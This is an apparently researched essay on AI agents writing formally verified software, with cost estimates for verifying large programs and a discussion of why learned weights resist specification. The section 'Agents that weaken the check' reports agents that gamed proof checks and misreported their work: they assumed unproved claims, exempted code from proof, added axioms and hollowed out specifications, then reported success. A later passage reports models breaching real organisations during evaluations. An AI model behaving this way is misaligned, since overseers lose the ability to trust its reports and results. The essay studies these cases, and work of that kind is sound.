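Agents have also produced much larger programs with weaker guarantees. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that agents wrote at secunet, a German company. They used SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for verification. Its annotations state what each function requires and guarantees. A tool called GNATprove turns the code and annotations into small mathematical claims, called proof obligations, which automatic solvers try to prove. The agents wrote both the code and the annotations, while a supervisor gave general direction.

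The collection has 77,700 lines and 49,280 obligations, all proved. Both totals include a hash map, a kind of lookup table, that a person wrote.

| Software | Thousands of lines | Obligations | Obligations per thousand lines | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33.1 | 34,820 | 1,052 | Correct results for three groups of functions; otherwise no run-time errors |
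| Certificate authority | 17.3 | 2,696 | 156 | Correct parsing; otherwise no run-time errors |
| TLS and chat client | 15.0 | 3,496 | 233 | No run-time errors |
| IKEv2 (for private networks) | 6.7 | 2,039 | 304 | No run-time errors |
| SSH (for remote login) | 3.8 | 1,190 | 313 | No run-time errors |
| Hash map, written by a person | 1.8 | 5,039 | 2,799 | Correct results |

A program without run-time errors never overflows a number, reads outside a list or uses a value before setting it, but it can still compute the wrong answer. The hash map, with its proof of full functional correctness, has about nine times as many obligations per line as the SSH program. The total of 49,280 obligations is therefore a poor measure of how much of the collection's behaviour the proofs cover.

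Philipp claims that this approach took 20 to 40 times less human work than comparable verification by hand. The estimate is based on one module, a cryptographic scheme called FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed six weeks, about 240 hours, to write a similar module and prove that it had no run-time errors. Supervising the agents took about six hours, which gives the factor of 40. Philipp lowers the factor to 20 to allow for review and preparing the agents' instructions, and calls the comparison illustrative only.

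Two defects passed every proof. One involved encryption keys, which SSH derives by hashing four values in a fixed order: a shared secret, a summary of the opening exchange, a letter that identifies the key, and a session number. The agent swapped the second and third values. When Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the connection seemed to open normally because that stage doesn't use the derived keys, but the first encrypted message failed. Testing two copies of the agent's program against each other would not have revealed the defect, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

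The other defect was in FrodoKEM, which comes in several sizes. The agent's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. The official test cases passed for that size and failed for the larger ones.

According to the paper's own table, the proofs about FrodoKEM cover only run-time errors, so there was no proof about what the encoder should compute, although Philipp presents the encoder as a correct proof of a wrong specification. A proof of functional correctness against an accurate specification would have failed, both for the encoder and for the swapped values in SSH. Both cases show the danger of proving too little, which is tempting when the tool reports success either way.

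### Benchmarks

Benchmarks show more clearly what agents can prove, because people set the specifications in advance. Agents do best when they have to prove one lemma at a time.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) gave Claude Code lemmas from existing projects and let it try each one up to 30 times, with error messages after every failure. Claude Code proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, all 217 in a verification of Rust libraries, and all 318 in a library about formal languages, where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight. It also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet translated from Iris's Rocq version into Lean.

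This is impressive, since Iris proofs can take experts days. But people had already written the definitions and divided the theory into lemmas, which is much of the difficulty. The original proofs are also public, so the model may have seen them during training, and even the 72 Lean lemmas had counterparts in Rocq.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, tested their method on lemmas from seL4's proofs. They trained small language models on other seL4 proofs to suggest proof steps one at a time. Isabelle ran each suggestion, other tools discarded steps that led to something false, and the search continued from the most promising states. If the search failed, Isabelle's standard automatic prover, Sledgehammer, tried to finish the proof.

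The best model proved 77.6% of the lemmas, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. Most of the lemmas had short proofs. The model proved about 20% of the 393 lemmas whose human proofs exceeded ten lines, and the lemmas it proved accounted for 36.2% of the lines of human proof in the test. Even if people had stated every lemma, they would therefore still have had to do some of seL4's 11 person-years of proof work. These models were far smaller than the one in Kan and colleagues' study, so their failures don't show that a stronger agent couldn't write the longer seL4 proofs.

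Whole programs are harder. For *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 software projects into Lean and gave each a set of specifications, 2,705 in total. In the main version of the test, an agent had 90 minutes to write the program and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, completed 27 projects in this version and 25 in the other, where the program was supplied. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 8 and 10, respectively. Ten projects were not completed by any agent in either version.

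GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. A project has 63 on average, so if each had an independent 87.3% chance of success, the agent would complete a project of that size about once in 5,000 attempts. It completed projects far more often than that because its failures clustered. In the projects it could not finish, many of the unproved specifications depended on the same few invariants, which it had not found. More attempts at the individual proofs would probably not have helped, but more time might have, at least for the other agents, some of which were still writing proofs when their 90 minutes ran out.

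Agents sometimes made the proof easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler one. They did this in five runs and proved all 250 specifications. When the same agents had to use the original algorithms, they proved 201. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient, so an easier proof can mean a slower program.

### Agents that weaken the check

An agent that can't prove a claim may change the claim or assume it. Philipp's agent assumed claims while working on ML-KEM, a cryptographic scheme. SPARK has an instruction that makes the prover accept a statement without proof. The agent put it where proof obligations had failed, and reported success. Philipp found this by reading the code and added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent then began marking parts of the code as exempt from proof, which had the same effect. Philipp could not forbid all exemptions,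 because some code, such as the part that connects to the network, has to be exempt.

An agent working on xv6 also altered the kernel's code when it could not prove that a function for allocating file records was correct. It then added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. These changes hid a defect that the agent had not recognised. Earlier in the project, agents had often changed a function's specification to make its proof easier, sometimes until the specification guaranteed nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made this less common by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files, so that it was clear which files an agent could change.

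In *Vero*, the graders rejected the best agent's proofs as cheating for 14% of the specifications it failed to prove. The graders copy only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a clean version of the project, reject unapproved axioms, and use a second language model to look for subtler tricks. Kan and colleagues' system also blocks new axioms and unfinished proofs, and checks that no lemma is missing.

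In all these cases the agents changed what the checker had to check, and none exploited a flaw in the checker's logic. Automatic tools can catch many such changes. For example, Rocq can list every axiom that a theorem depends on.

Such a list does not reveal that a theorem is true but useless. Near the end of the xv6 project, the researchers asked an agent whether the work was complete, expecting it to say yes. It reported that the theorem about surviving crashes assumed a brand-new disk after every restart, so the theorem did not establish whether files survived. Rocq had correctly accepted the proof, and an agent had recorded the assumption in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

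### What has not become cheap

Proof now takes little work where people have settled the statement and the main definitions. Experts still need to spend time designing those definitions, specifying the program and checking that the theorem matches what people mean.

The part people must check is at least much smaller than the proof. To understand xv6's main theorem, a person must read about 4,600 lines of definitions, or 0.3% of the Rocq code. The theorem also depends on the processor model, which adds 21,000 lines. Reading that model may not be enough, since Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a defect in it only when a proof about memory failed. They also ran 77 small test programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences from their model of the whole computer. In one serious case, their model of the disk carried out requests in order, while the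 emulated disk could reorder them, so a proof based on the old model would have applied to a disk that behaves differently from the one xv6 uses.

Agents can help with some of this checking. Ye and colleagues let them submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet, or that the reference program violated it. This revealed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. This method can't reveal a specification that describes the wrong behavior but that a program can still meet.

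Maintaining proofs also takes less work now, at least for routine changes. Recompiling xv6 moves most of its code to new addresses, which breaks proofs throughout the project. Agents repaired the proofs after 26 updates, typically taking 35 minutes and two prompts per update. The slowest repair took 12 hours, after a programmer added a check that changed a specification. Strengthening the specifications of system calls was slower, because the researchers found the gaps one at a time and each revision took about an hour.

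seL4's accounts suggest how much these other tasks matter. If its proofs and tools had cost nothing, designing and writing the kernel and its specifications would still have taken 2.7 person-years, about an eighth of the total. Cheaper proof alone could therefore have made seL4 at most about eight times cheaper, unless agents had also taken over some of the design. Even that may be optimistic. Invariants took 80% of the effort in seL4's design proof, and finding the right invariants is what the agents in *Vero* often failed to do, and what Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to help with in xv6's file system.

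## How long would a large program take on these figures?

A program of one million lines is about 115 times as long as seL4 and 150 times as long as xv6's kernel. The simplest way to estimate the work it would take is to multiply the work each of those projects took by its ratio. This works only if people can split the program into pieces about as large as those kernels and prove each piece correct separately, which is doubtful for many large programs.

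### Multiplying up

seL4's 8,700 lines took about 20 person-years, or one person-year for every 435 lines. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. A team of five, the average size of seL4's, would need 460 years. A team of 230 would need ten, if its members could share the work evenly. At roughly $400 a line (seL4's $362, rounded up), the program would cost about $400 million.

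These figures could be too high, because later projects can reuse seL4's tools and libraries. The seL4 team expected a second, similar kernel to take 8 person-years and cost $127 a line. At that rate, a program 115 times as large would take 920 person-years and cost about $130 million. The highest published figures, 22.7 person-years and $700 a line, give 2,600 person-years and $700 million.

Two researchers using AI agents verified xv6's 6,657 lines in 102 days. At that rate, a million lines would take them 150 times as long, or about 15,300 days (42 years). If the work could be split into independent parts, 42 such teams could finish in a year. The total effort would be 84 person-years, or about 140 if all 102 days were working days, including weekends.

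Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent some of the 102 days building their framework for proofs about the hardware. If that work took half the time and didn't have to be repeated, one team would need about 21 years for the million lines.

The agents' computing costs are harder to estimate. The xv6 subscriptions cost under $3,000, which scales to under $450,000. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) gives a much higher figure. It counts 70,000 to 140,000 goals in seL4's proofs and prices each at $12.60, the average that AxProverBase, an AI prover, spent per benchmark problem. That comes to $0.9 to $1.8 million for seL4, and about $90 to $180 million for a program a hundred times as long. This is probably too high, since many of seL4's goals must be easier than a benchmark problem. The xv6 figure may be too low, because a subscription can cost less than paying for each call.

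### Finding and fixing

Suppose a team looks for defects instead of proving the program correct, and the program starts with 1,000 defects, or one per thousand lines. If the team removes a fraction r of the remaining defects each year and nobody adds any, then 1,000 × (1 − r)^n defects are left after n years.

Most programs keep changing, though. NASA changed about 11% of the Space Shuttle's software a year. If programmers change 100,000 of the million lines each year, they will add 10 defects a year at the Shuttle team's best rate of 0.1 per thousand changed lines, and 100 at a more ordinary rate of one. Call the yearly addition a. As in the earlier examples, the stock settles where removals match additions, which is at a/r. Every year the gap between the stock and this level shrinks by the factor 1 − r, so after n years the stock is

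a/r + (1,000 − a/r)(1 − r)^n

With r = 50% and a = 10, the program has about 51 defects after five years and 21 after ten, and the number never falls below 20.

The 6% removal rate in the table is the share of the Shuttle's latent defects that caused failures in 1988. The other two rates are assumptions. The third column gives the time until the expected number of defects falls to 0.05, which means about a 95% chance of having none if the defects are independent.

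| Removed each year | Years until fewer than 1 is expected, no new code | Years until 0.05 are expected, no new code | Lasting level with 10 new defects a year | Lasting level with 100 new defects a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 112 | 160 | 167 | 1,667 |
| 50% | 10 | 14 | 20 | 200 |
| 90% | 3 | 4 | 11 | 111 |

At 6% removal and 100 new defects a year, the program gets worse, because it started with only 1,000.

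The initial number of defects has little effect on the time required. Starting with 10,000 would add only 3.3 years if half the remaining defects were removed each year. The removal rate matters far more, and it probably won't stay constant. If 500 hard defects have a half-life of 20 years, as in the earlier example, it takes about 180 years for the expected number remaining to fall below one.

A team that removes half the defects each year could keep the expected number down to 0.05 only if its programmers added no more than one defect every 40 years. That would be one defect per four million lines changed, a rate 400 times lower than the Shuttle team's best, so in practice the program would have to stop changing.

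This approach can also take more labour than proof. The Shuttle's 275 people maintained 420,000 lines. At the same ratio, a million lines would need about 655 people, whose labour would reach the 2,300 person-years needed for a hand proof in three and a half years. This somewhat overstates the labour, because the Shuttle team also maintained a lot of ground software.

### When proof grows faster than the program

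Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof. The lemmas came from seL4 and from the two largest software projects in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs. This study found the square law mentioned earlier, by which a statement twice as large needs about four times as much proof.

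*Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, explains that the researchers measured a statement's size by counting the different definitions in it, leaving out any that its proof never mentions. Without that correction, the relationship is usually much weaker, because people often state a lemma in more detail than it requires, which makes the statement larger but not the proof. Planners don't have the proof yet, so they would have to guess which definitions to leave out. A later study by Blanchette and colleagues found a good fit in only about 50 of some 200 entries in the Archive, though software verification was heavily represented among them.

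The square law comes from measurements of single statements, and a longer program doesn't necessarily have larger statements. Proving two unrelated programs with 10,000 lemmas each takes twice as much work as proving one. If the law did hold for whole programs, a program 115 times as long as seL4 would take about 13,200 times as much work, or 264,000 person-years. Klein and colleagues warn that growth like this would limit how far anyone could scale proof by hand.

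Statements get larger when the parts of a program affect one another. If a program has 100 operations and 100 invariants, and any operation could break any invariant, people have to check 10,000 combinations. A program twice as large, with 200 of each, has 40,000. Suppose instead that the original program consists of ten modules, each with ten operations and ten invariants, and no module can touch another's data. Each module then has 100 combinations, for a total of 1,000.

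The total effort therefore depends on the size of the pieces. If the square law holds within a piece of p lines, that piece takes 20 × (p/8,700)² person-years. A program of 1,000,000 lines has 1,000,000/p such pieces, so it takes about 2,300 × (p/8,700) person-years.

| Lines in each piece | Number of pieces | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 870 | 1,149 | 230 |
| 8,700 | 115 | 2,300 |
| 87,000 | 11 or 12 | 23,000 |
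| 1,000,000 | 1 | 264,000 |

The estimate of 2,300 person-years is thus the special case in which every piece is the size of seL4.

Splitting a program into smaller pieces saves less effort than the table shows. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, Heiser points out that the specifications of the pieces are almost certainly longer in total than the specification of the whole, and that somebody also has to prove that the pieces work together. If describing the connections makes each specification 20% longer, the effort rises by 44% (1.2² = 1.44). Heiser also suspects that part of a proof's length doesn't follow the square law and matters more in small systems, so 230 person-years is probably too low.

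### Predicting the effort in advance

The group behind seL4 has looked for ways to estimate how much work a proof will take before starting it. Across seL4's system functions, the length of the C code had a correlation of 0.92 with the length of the abstract specification and 0.95 with the length of the executable one, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Its correlation with function points, which the researchers counted from the user manual, was only 0.19. Functions that call a long and complicated deletion routine scored low on function points.

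Specifications grow in proportion to code. seL4 has about 4,900 lines of specification for 8,500 lines of code. At that ratio, a million lines of code would need about 580,000 lines of specification, and people would have to judge whether all of it described what they wanted. Klein and colleagues recommend proving shorter, more general properties of a long specification, such as integrity.

Trustworthy Systems reports that Staples and colleagues found strong linear relationships between effort in person-weeks and lines of proof in nine projects connected with seL4, both for whole projects and for individuals.

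These results suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, but nobody at Trustworthy Systems had turned this into a working forecast when Klein and colleagues wrote. The ratio of proof size to the square of statement size varied widely between projects. The researchers also measured finished specifications, whereas a planner has only a draft that the proof will change.

Progress is hard to measure even once the work has begun. Klein (2016), in slides also titled *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, says that there is no such thing as a 95% proof. Donaldson explains that a minor lemma may turn out to need an extra condition, which people then have to add to every theorem that depends on the lemma.

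When AI agents write the proofs, proof length is a poor guide to human effort. People wrote about 15,000 lines of seL4's proofs per person-year, while the xv6 agents produced 1.4 to 2.3 million lines per person-year of the researchers' time. A forecast for a project that uses agents would have to count the design decisions people still make, and no study has yet shown how the number of those decisions grows with program size.

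### Adding people

The xv6 project keeps specifications and proofs in separate files, which also makes the work easier to divide. Each function's proof assumes that the functions it calls meet their specifications, and another file links it to the proofs that they do. Once two agents agree on the specifications that both their proofs rely on, they can write those proofs independently.

The difficulty is keeping those specifications fixed. Donaldson quotes members of the seL4 project, who wrote that the interfaces between people's tasks are "rarely small or stable". Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of their work, because many other files depended on them. Agents also needed much closer supervision when revising old proofs than when writing new ones.

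Suppose that 10% of the 42 years of team time has to happen in sequence because the other teams must wait for the shared specifications. That part takes 4.2 years however many teams there are. Forty-two teams could do the rest in 0.9 years, for a total of 5.1. Ten times as many teams would still need 4.3 years. The 10% is only a guess, but even 2% would nearly double the original estimate of one year. To form 42 teams, the project would also have to recruit 84 people who could do what two experienced researchers did.

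### Proving a program that keeps changing

seL4's developers have maintained its proof for longer than they took to write it. Klein's slides quote a colleague's conclusion: "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever."

Maintenance would delay a proof of a large program, and could stop it from ever being finished. Suppose 500 people are proving the million lines by hand, which would take 4.6 years if the code didn't change, but programmers change 10% of it each year. When seL4's developers enlarged their early kernel, each 1% of code they added or changed required extra proof work equal to about 0.65% of the previous proof effort. At that rate, the team would finish in about five and a half years.

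The reply capability was more disruptive. Repairing the proof took at least 3.4% of the original effort for each 1% of the code changed. If every change were like that, the team would have to redo about a third of its finished proof each year. Progress would stop once the team had proved 64% of the program, because repairs would then occupy all 500 people.

Automatic provers have maintenance problems too. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon Web Services, which uses the verification language Dafny, that small, seemingly unrelated edits can make a proof fail. In one product, this happened more often as the code grew, until it delayed releases.

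Agents may help most with updating proofs when code changes, since they repaired all of xv6's proofs within hours whenever the researchers changed and recompiled the kernel. Donaldson thinks that if agents can do this largely on their own, the old objection that real programs change too much to be proved correct will be much weaker. Changes that alter the specifications will still take longer.

### Proving less

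People can reduce the work by writing code in a language that makes proof easier. Klein and colleagues describe Cogent, the language used to write the BilbyFS file system. Its compiler produces C code and a proof that the C correctly implements the Cogent program. People can then prove the remaining properties of the Cogent program without having to worry about invalid pointers or overlapping memory.

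At the rates measured for BilbyFS and seL4, verifying a million lines would take about 575 person-years in Cogent and 1,375 in C. The Cogent paper claims a smaller saving, of a third to a half, because only two of BilbyFS's operations had been proved. Cogent has no loops or recursion, and programmers must write some data structures in C and verify them separately.

Proving only a small core correct, and using it to confine everything else, saves more time. Boeing tried this in a US military research programme on the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The seL4 kernel ran the flight-planning software alongside a copy of Linux that contained unverified programs, and prevented Linux from interfering with the critical parts. Professional attackers, given full control of Linux, could not break out of it or disrupt the rest of the system. They had succeeded against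 the programme's original vehicles. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the system secure.

If only 20,000 of the million lines had to be correct, and a verified kernel could confine the rest, proving those 20,000 lines correct at seL4's rate would take 46 person-years. A team working at xv6's rate would need about ten months.

The other 980,000 lines would still have about 980 defects, at one per thousand lines. xv6's theorem guarantees that when a user runs an unverified program in a sandbox, the kernel stays safe and the program can't change files it hasn't been given access to. But the program can still print anything on the console until the next restart. Confining unverified code this way works well when the code is a convenience, such as a passenger's entertainment system. It does little for a program whose main output comes from the unverified part.

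The ranges below cover only the inputs used in these calculations, so the true figures could easily fall outside them.

| Approach | Estimate | What moves it most |
|---|---|---|
| Proof by hand, in pieces the size of seL4 | 920–2,600 person-years; $130–700 million | Size of the pieces: ten times larger means ten times the work |
| Proof by hand, as a single piece | Up to 264,000 person-years | Whether the square law holds for whole programs |
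| Proof with agents, one team of two | 21–42 years | How much of the framework the team can reuse |
| Proof with agents, 42 teams | 1–5 years | Share of the work that must happen in sequence |
| Computing for the agents | $0.5–180 million | Price of each proof goal |
| Finding and fixing, no new code | 4–160 years for a 95% chance of no defects | Yearly removal rate, especially for hard defects |
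| Finding and fixing, 10% of the code changing each year | Never finished; 11–1,670 defects remain | Yearly removal rate, then defects in new code |
| Proof of a 20,000-line core only | 18–52 person-years by hand; about 10 months for one team with agents | Size of the core |

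## Do these figures apply to an AI system?

These estimates are for programs that people write line by line. An AI system contains plenty of such code, and the figures apply to that code fairly well. But most of what a language model does depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody wrote. A training program starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly so that the model's output scores better. It is hard even to say what would count as a defect in the weights.

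| Layer | What it does | Can people write a specification? | What people have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and numerical libraries | Adjusts the weights | Yes, since the code should carry out known mathematics | Counts of reported defects |
| Serving software | Runs the trained model for users | Yes | Counts of defects, and the share of requests affected |
| Data and reward code | Determines what training favours | For the code, but not for what the data should teach | Individual cases |
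| Weights | Determine the model's output | Only for narrow properties | Failure rates on chosen tests |
| Tools and permissions | Let the model act on other systems | Yes, for what it may reach | Individual cases |

### Training code and numerical libraries

Programmers usually build training code on large libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (2022) cites an earlier study in which TensorFlow defects had much the same causes and symptoms as defects in traditional software. Incorrect arithmetic is especially troublesome in training code because the program often keeps running, and the only sign is a model that learns badly.

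In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such defects in the part of PyTorch that turns a model written in Python into faster machine code. They collected 296 reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them (19%), a compiled model gave wrong output with no error message. One such defect kept the language model OLMo from learning properly.

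Li and colleagues also examined 116 confirmed defects of this kind. The most common group, about a fifth of them, involved changing numbers in place. Suppose x is a list of numbers and y is another name for its first half. Doubling the numbers in y also changes x, because x and y share memory. A compiler that doesn't account for this may keep using the old values of x.

Li and colleagues tried five existing testing tools on a set of defects, and together the tools found only 33.8% of them. The researchers also used a language model to alter existing tests and found 23 new defects, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed. As with Firefox, the number of known defects rose because people had found a better way to search for them.

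Comparing the output of several compilers, as Yang and colleagues did with Csmith, is harder for numerical programs because they round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. If a compiler reorders a sum for speed, somebody has to decide how large a difference counts as a defect. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) concludes that no universal test can catch every silent defect, since the right result depends on the operation and its context. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes a clearer case, a PyTorch defect in which the compiler assumed that a number was always positive when it could be zero.

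Many silent defects are in the code around a model. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a tool for checking models before training, examines 27 silent defects from two collections. The tool could not have detected 21 of them because they were in code such as the training loop or the data loader. In one, the program shuffled inputs and labels separately, so examples received each other's labels. *TTrace* (2025) reports 11 known silent defects in two NVIDIA libraries used for training across many processors, and three new ones that NVIDIA confirmed. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) finds that complex defects in such software stay open longer than others.

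"Bug-free" has a clear meaning for all this code, and people could prove much of it correct with the methods used for seL4. Repairs can take longer than in ordinary software, though, because fixing the code doesn't remove a defect's effects from weights already trained with it. Developers may have to repeat the training.

### Serving software

An inference engine runs a trained model to answer users' requests. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 958 of 2,488 closed defect reports from five open-source engines and judged 929 of them genuine. At that rate, the full set would contain about 2,400 defects. More than 35% of the genuine defects in the sample did not cause a crash. The number of reports is a poor guide to an engine's quality, since vLLM had 1,200 and the more popular Llama.cpp had 184, perhaps because their developers label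 reports differently. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of vLLM and another widely used library in which existing tests had missed most of the defects.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three defects that made its model Claude give worse answers in August and September 2025. The first appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August engineers changed how they spread requests among servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

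The second defect was a configuration mistake that sometimes made the model put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

The third defect was in a compiler. To choose the next token (a word or part of a word), the software calculates a probability for each candidate and picks at random from the likely ones. It calculated these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could be dropped from the list. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. The following August they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another defect. A routine that used approximation to find the most probable tokens quickly sometimes returned completely wrong results. These errors could depend on which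 operations ran before it or on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

Anthropic's tests missed all three defects, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Part of the difficulty is also statistical. If a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 80% right, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. A defect that affects 0.8% of answers and makes all of those wrong lowers the score by 0.64 points. The test would need about 16,000 questions for that drop to be twice the typical chance variation, and those questions would have to go through the same servers as users' requests.

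User complaints led Anthropic to investigate in late August. It released a fix for the first defect on 4 September, 30 days after the defect appeared, and finished installing it on Amazon's platform two weeks later.

### Rewards and permissions

One common kind of training gives each output a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model's weights to raise it. In 2019 OpenAI was training a language model on people's ratings of its text when a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Training then favoured whatever people rated lowest. OpenAI had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce it, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training had finished.

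This was an ordinary defect. A specification requiring higher rewards for better-rated text would have ruled it out, and a short test could have caught it. But no proof about the reward code could show that the ratings captured what people wanted.

Permissions determine what a model can reach when it runs programs or uses a network. It is much easier to specify which systems a model may reach than what it should do there. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The seL4 team's formal language for access rights is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, though it can't help if the engineers intended the wrong rights.

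### Why the weights are different

A model with fixed weights is a program that does exact arithmetic, so people can prove theorems about it, but it is hard to know what to prove. A programmer who writes binary search has a reason for each line, and the proof follows those reasons. The developers of seL4 understood their own kernel, and invariants still took most of the effort in its design proof. Training leaves no record of why a weight has its value, and nobody knows whether a large model has useful invariants.

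Defect density has no obvious meaning for an AI model, which has no lines of code to count and no programmer who made a mistake in one of them. Failure rates still make sense, since a model can, for example, get 2% of the questions in a test wrong. A model can also be bug-free in the sense that nobody has yet seen it fail. The stricter sense, never deviating from a specification, applies only if the model has a specification.

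People have proved narrow properties of small networks. The best known is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to an image x and to every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most a small number ε. One way to prove it is to track ranges of values through the network. For example, if an artificial neuron computes max(0, 2a − b), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. This range is then used to calculate the ranges in the next layer. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score for the right label is higher than the highest possible score for any other label.

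However, ranges lose information about how neurons' values are related. If two neurons both copy a and a third subtracts one from the other, the true answer is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width builds up from layer to layer. An exact method can treat each combination of sums above or below zero as a separate case, but 300 neurons have more than 10^90 combinations. Practical tools try to rule out most of these without checking them one by one.

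*Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the limit for such proofs at about a million neurons in specialised cases. It is an unsigned web page, so it is weak evidence for the exact number, but large language models are well beyond that limit.

The main problem is that the properties are so narrow, and bigger proofs would not change that. A network that called every image a stop sign would be perfectly robust. People would rather prove that the network recognises stop signs, but nobody can write a formula that picks out all the images of stop signs.

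### How much time would care add?

Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* compares two projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Both have the same ideas and similar computing power, but one takes every shortcut, while the other hurries where it can but is careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of producing an aligned AI, roughly one that does what people intend. It claims that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. A project that would take two years with every shortcut would therefore take at least three if done carefully, and a ten-year project would take at least twelve.

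Arbital supports this with analogies, two of which can be checked against the record above. The first is that NASA wrote "almost entirely bug-free code" for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. The Shuttle's software still had more than 300 latent defects in 1986. Its team did produce only about a fiftieth as many lines per person-year as Praxis did on Tokeneer, but Praxis was also very careful, so extra care doesn't explain most of the difference. The second is OpenBSD, whose developers, according to Arbital, probably spent much more than 50% extra time per feature on security. Ozment and Schechter's data don't include development time, but they show that people kept finding vulnerabilities for years.

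The 50% figure is much smaller than the four- to sixfold increase in work for seL4, but within the range expected for a repeat of that project. These ratios measure labour, whereas Arbital's claim is about calendar time. The seL4 team saved time by designing and proving in parallel, and the agents that verified xv6 wrote proofs far faster than people could.

Arbital's better arguments are about delays that extra people or faster proofs wouldn't remove. In a careful project, people have to approve the AI's major actions, and after a surprise they stop to find the cause instead of trying patches until the system runs again. These steps have to happen in sequence, like work on the shared specifications that limited the 42 teams in the earlier estimate.

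Arbital also argues that a careful project must strengthen every part of its system, because nobody knows in advance which part will fail. The Ericsson releases are good evidence for this, since defects found after release were spread across at least half of the code. Based on the software record, an AI project is therefore likely to be delayed, but the record can't show whether the delay would be 50%, because none of these teams had to find mistakes in learned weights.

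### Learning without failures

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, think that more time would not be enough to align artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people. They expect that humanity could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. But they argue that even with three hundred years, researchers who could never see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter would probably agree on a wrong theory. Scientists normally discover such mistakes when an experiment contradicts their theory, but here the decisive experiment could kill everyone.

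The software record supports part of this. Java's binary search had a published proof of correctness, but it failed when somebody used it on a longer list. Endeavour's crew discovered a mistake in the Shuttle's requirements during a rescue, after years of inspections had missed it. In both cases, a widely accepted argument that the software was correct turned out to be wrong, and people found the error by using the software.

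But people have also found deadly defects without anyone dying, including all six that Shuttle crews were exposed to. The seL4 proof also revealed defects that nobody had encountered in use. These teams could read their code, and they had simulators or models that resembled the real conditions. Researchers can't yet read an AI's weights the way these teams read code, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a test on a weaker AI resembles the situation that matters.

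In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, considers how engineers get things right the first time. His former colleagues built a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe that worked inside the sun's corona, where they could not try it out beforehand. Such engineers know exactly what their device must do and in what conditions. They use a model of how it works to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They also design tests whose measurements they can compare with the model, so even a test the device passes can reveal something they had misunderstood.

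Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called for hundreds of pages specifying how an AI should behave in different areas. A commenter on the post notes that AI companies already do much of their safety work by writing long documents about what a model should do when, for example, somebody asks for medical advice. Byrnes objects that this will not work for an AI that founds and runs companies. In 1994, Jeff Bezos could not have followed a specification for running a cloud computing business, because nobody had invented the business yet.

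Byrnes argues against specifying only what an AI must not do, such as break the law. He says a capable AI will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions if it follows only the letter of them, and if it follows the spirit, a long list adds nothing to "Don't do bad things". His second claim seems too strong, since a list can also settle cases on which reasonable people disagree. But the verified systems support his general point. xv6's theorem also describes what must not happen, and it works because Kaashoek and Zeldovich could define exactly what may appear on the console, but nobody has an equally exact definition of lawful behaviour.

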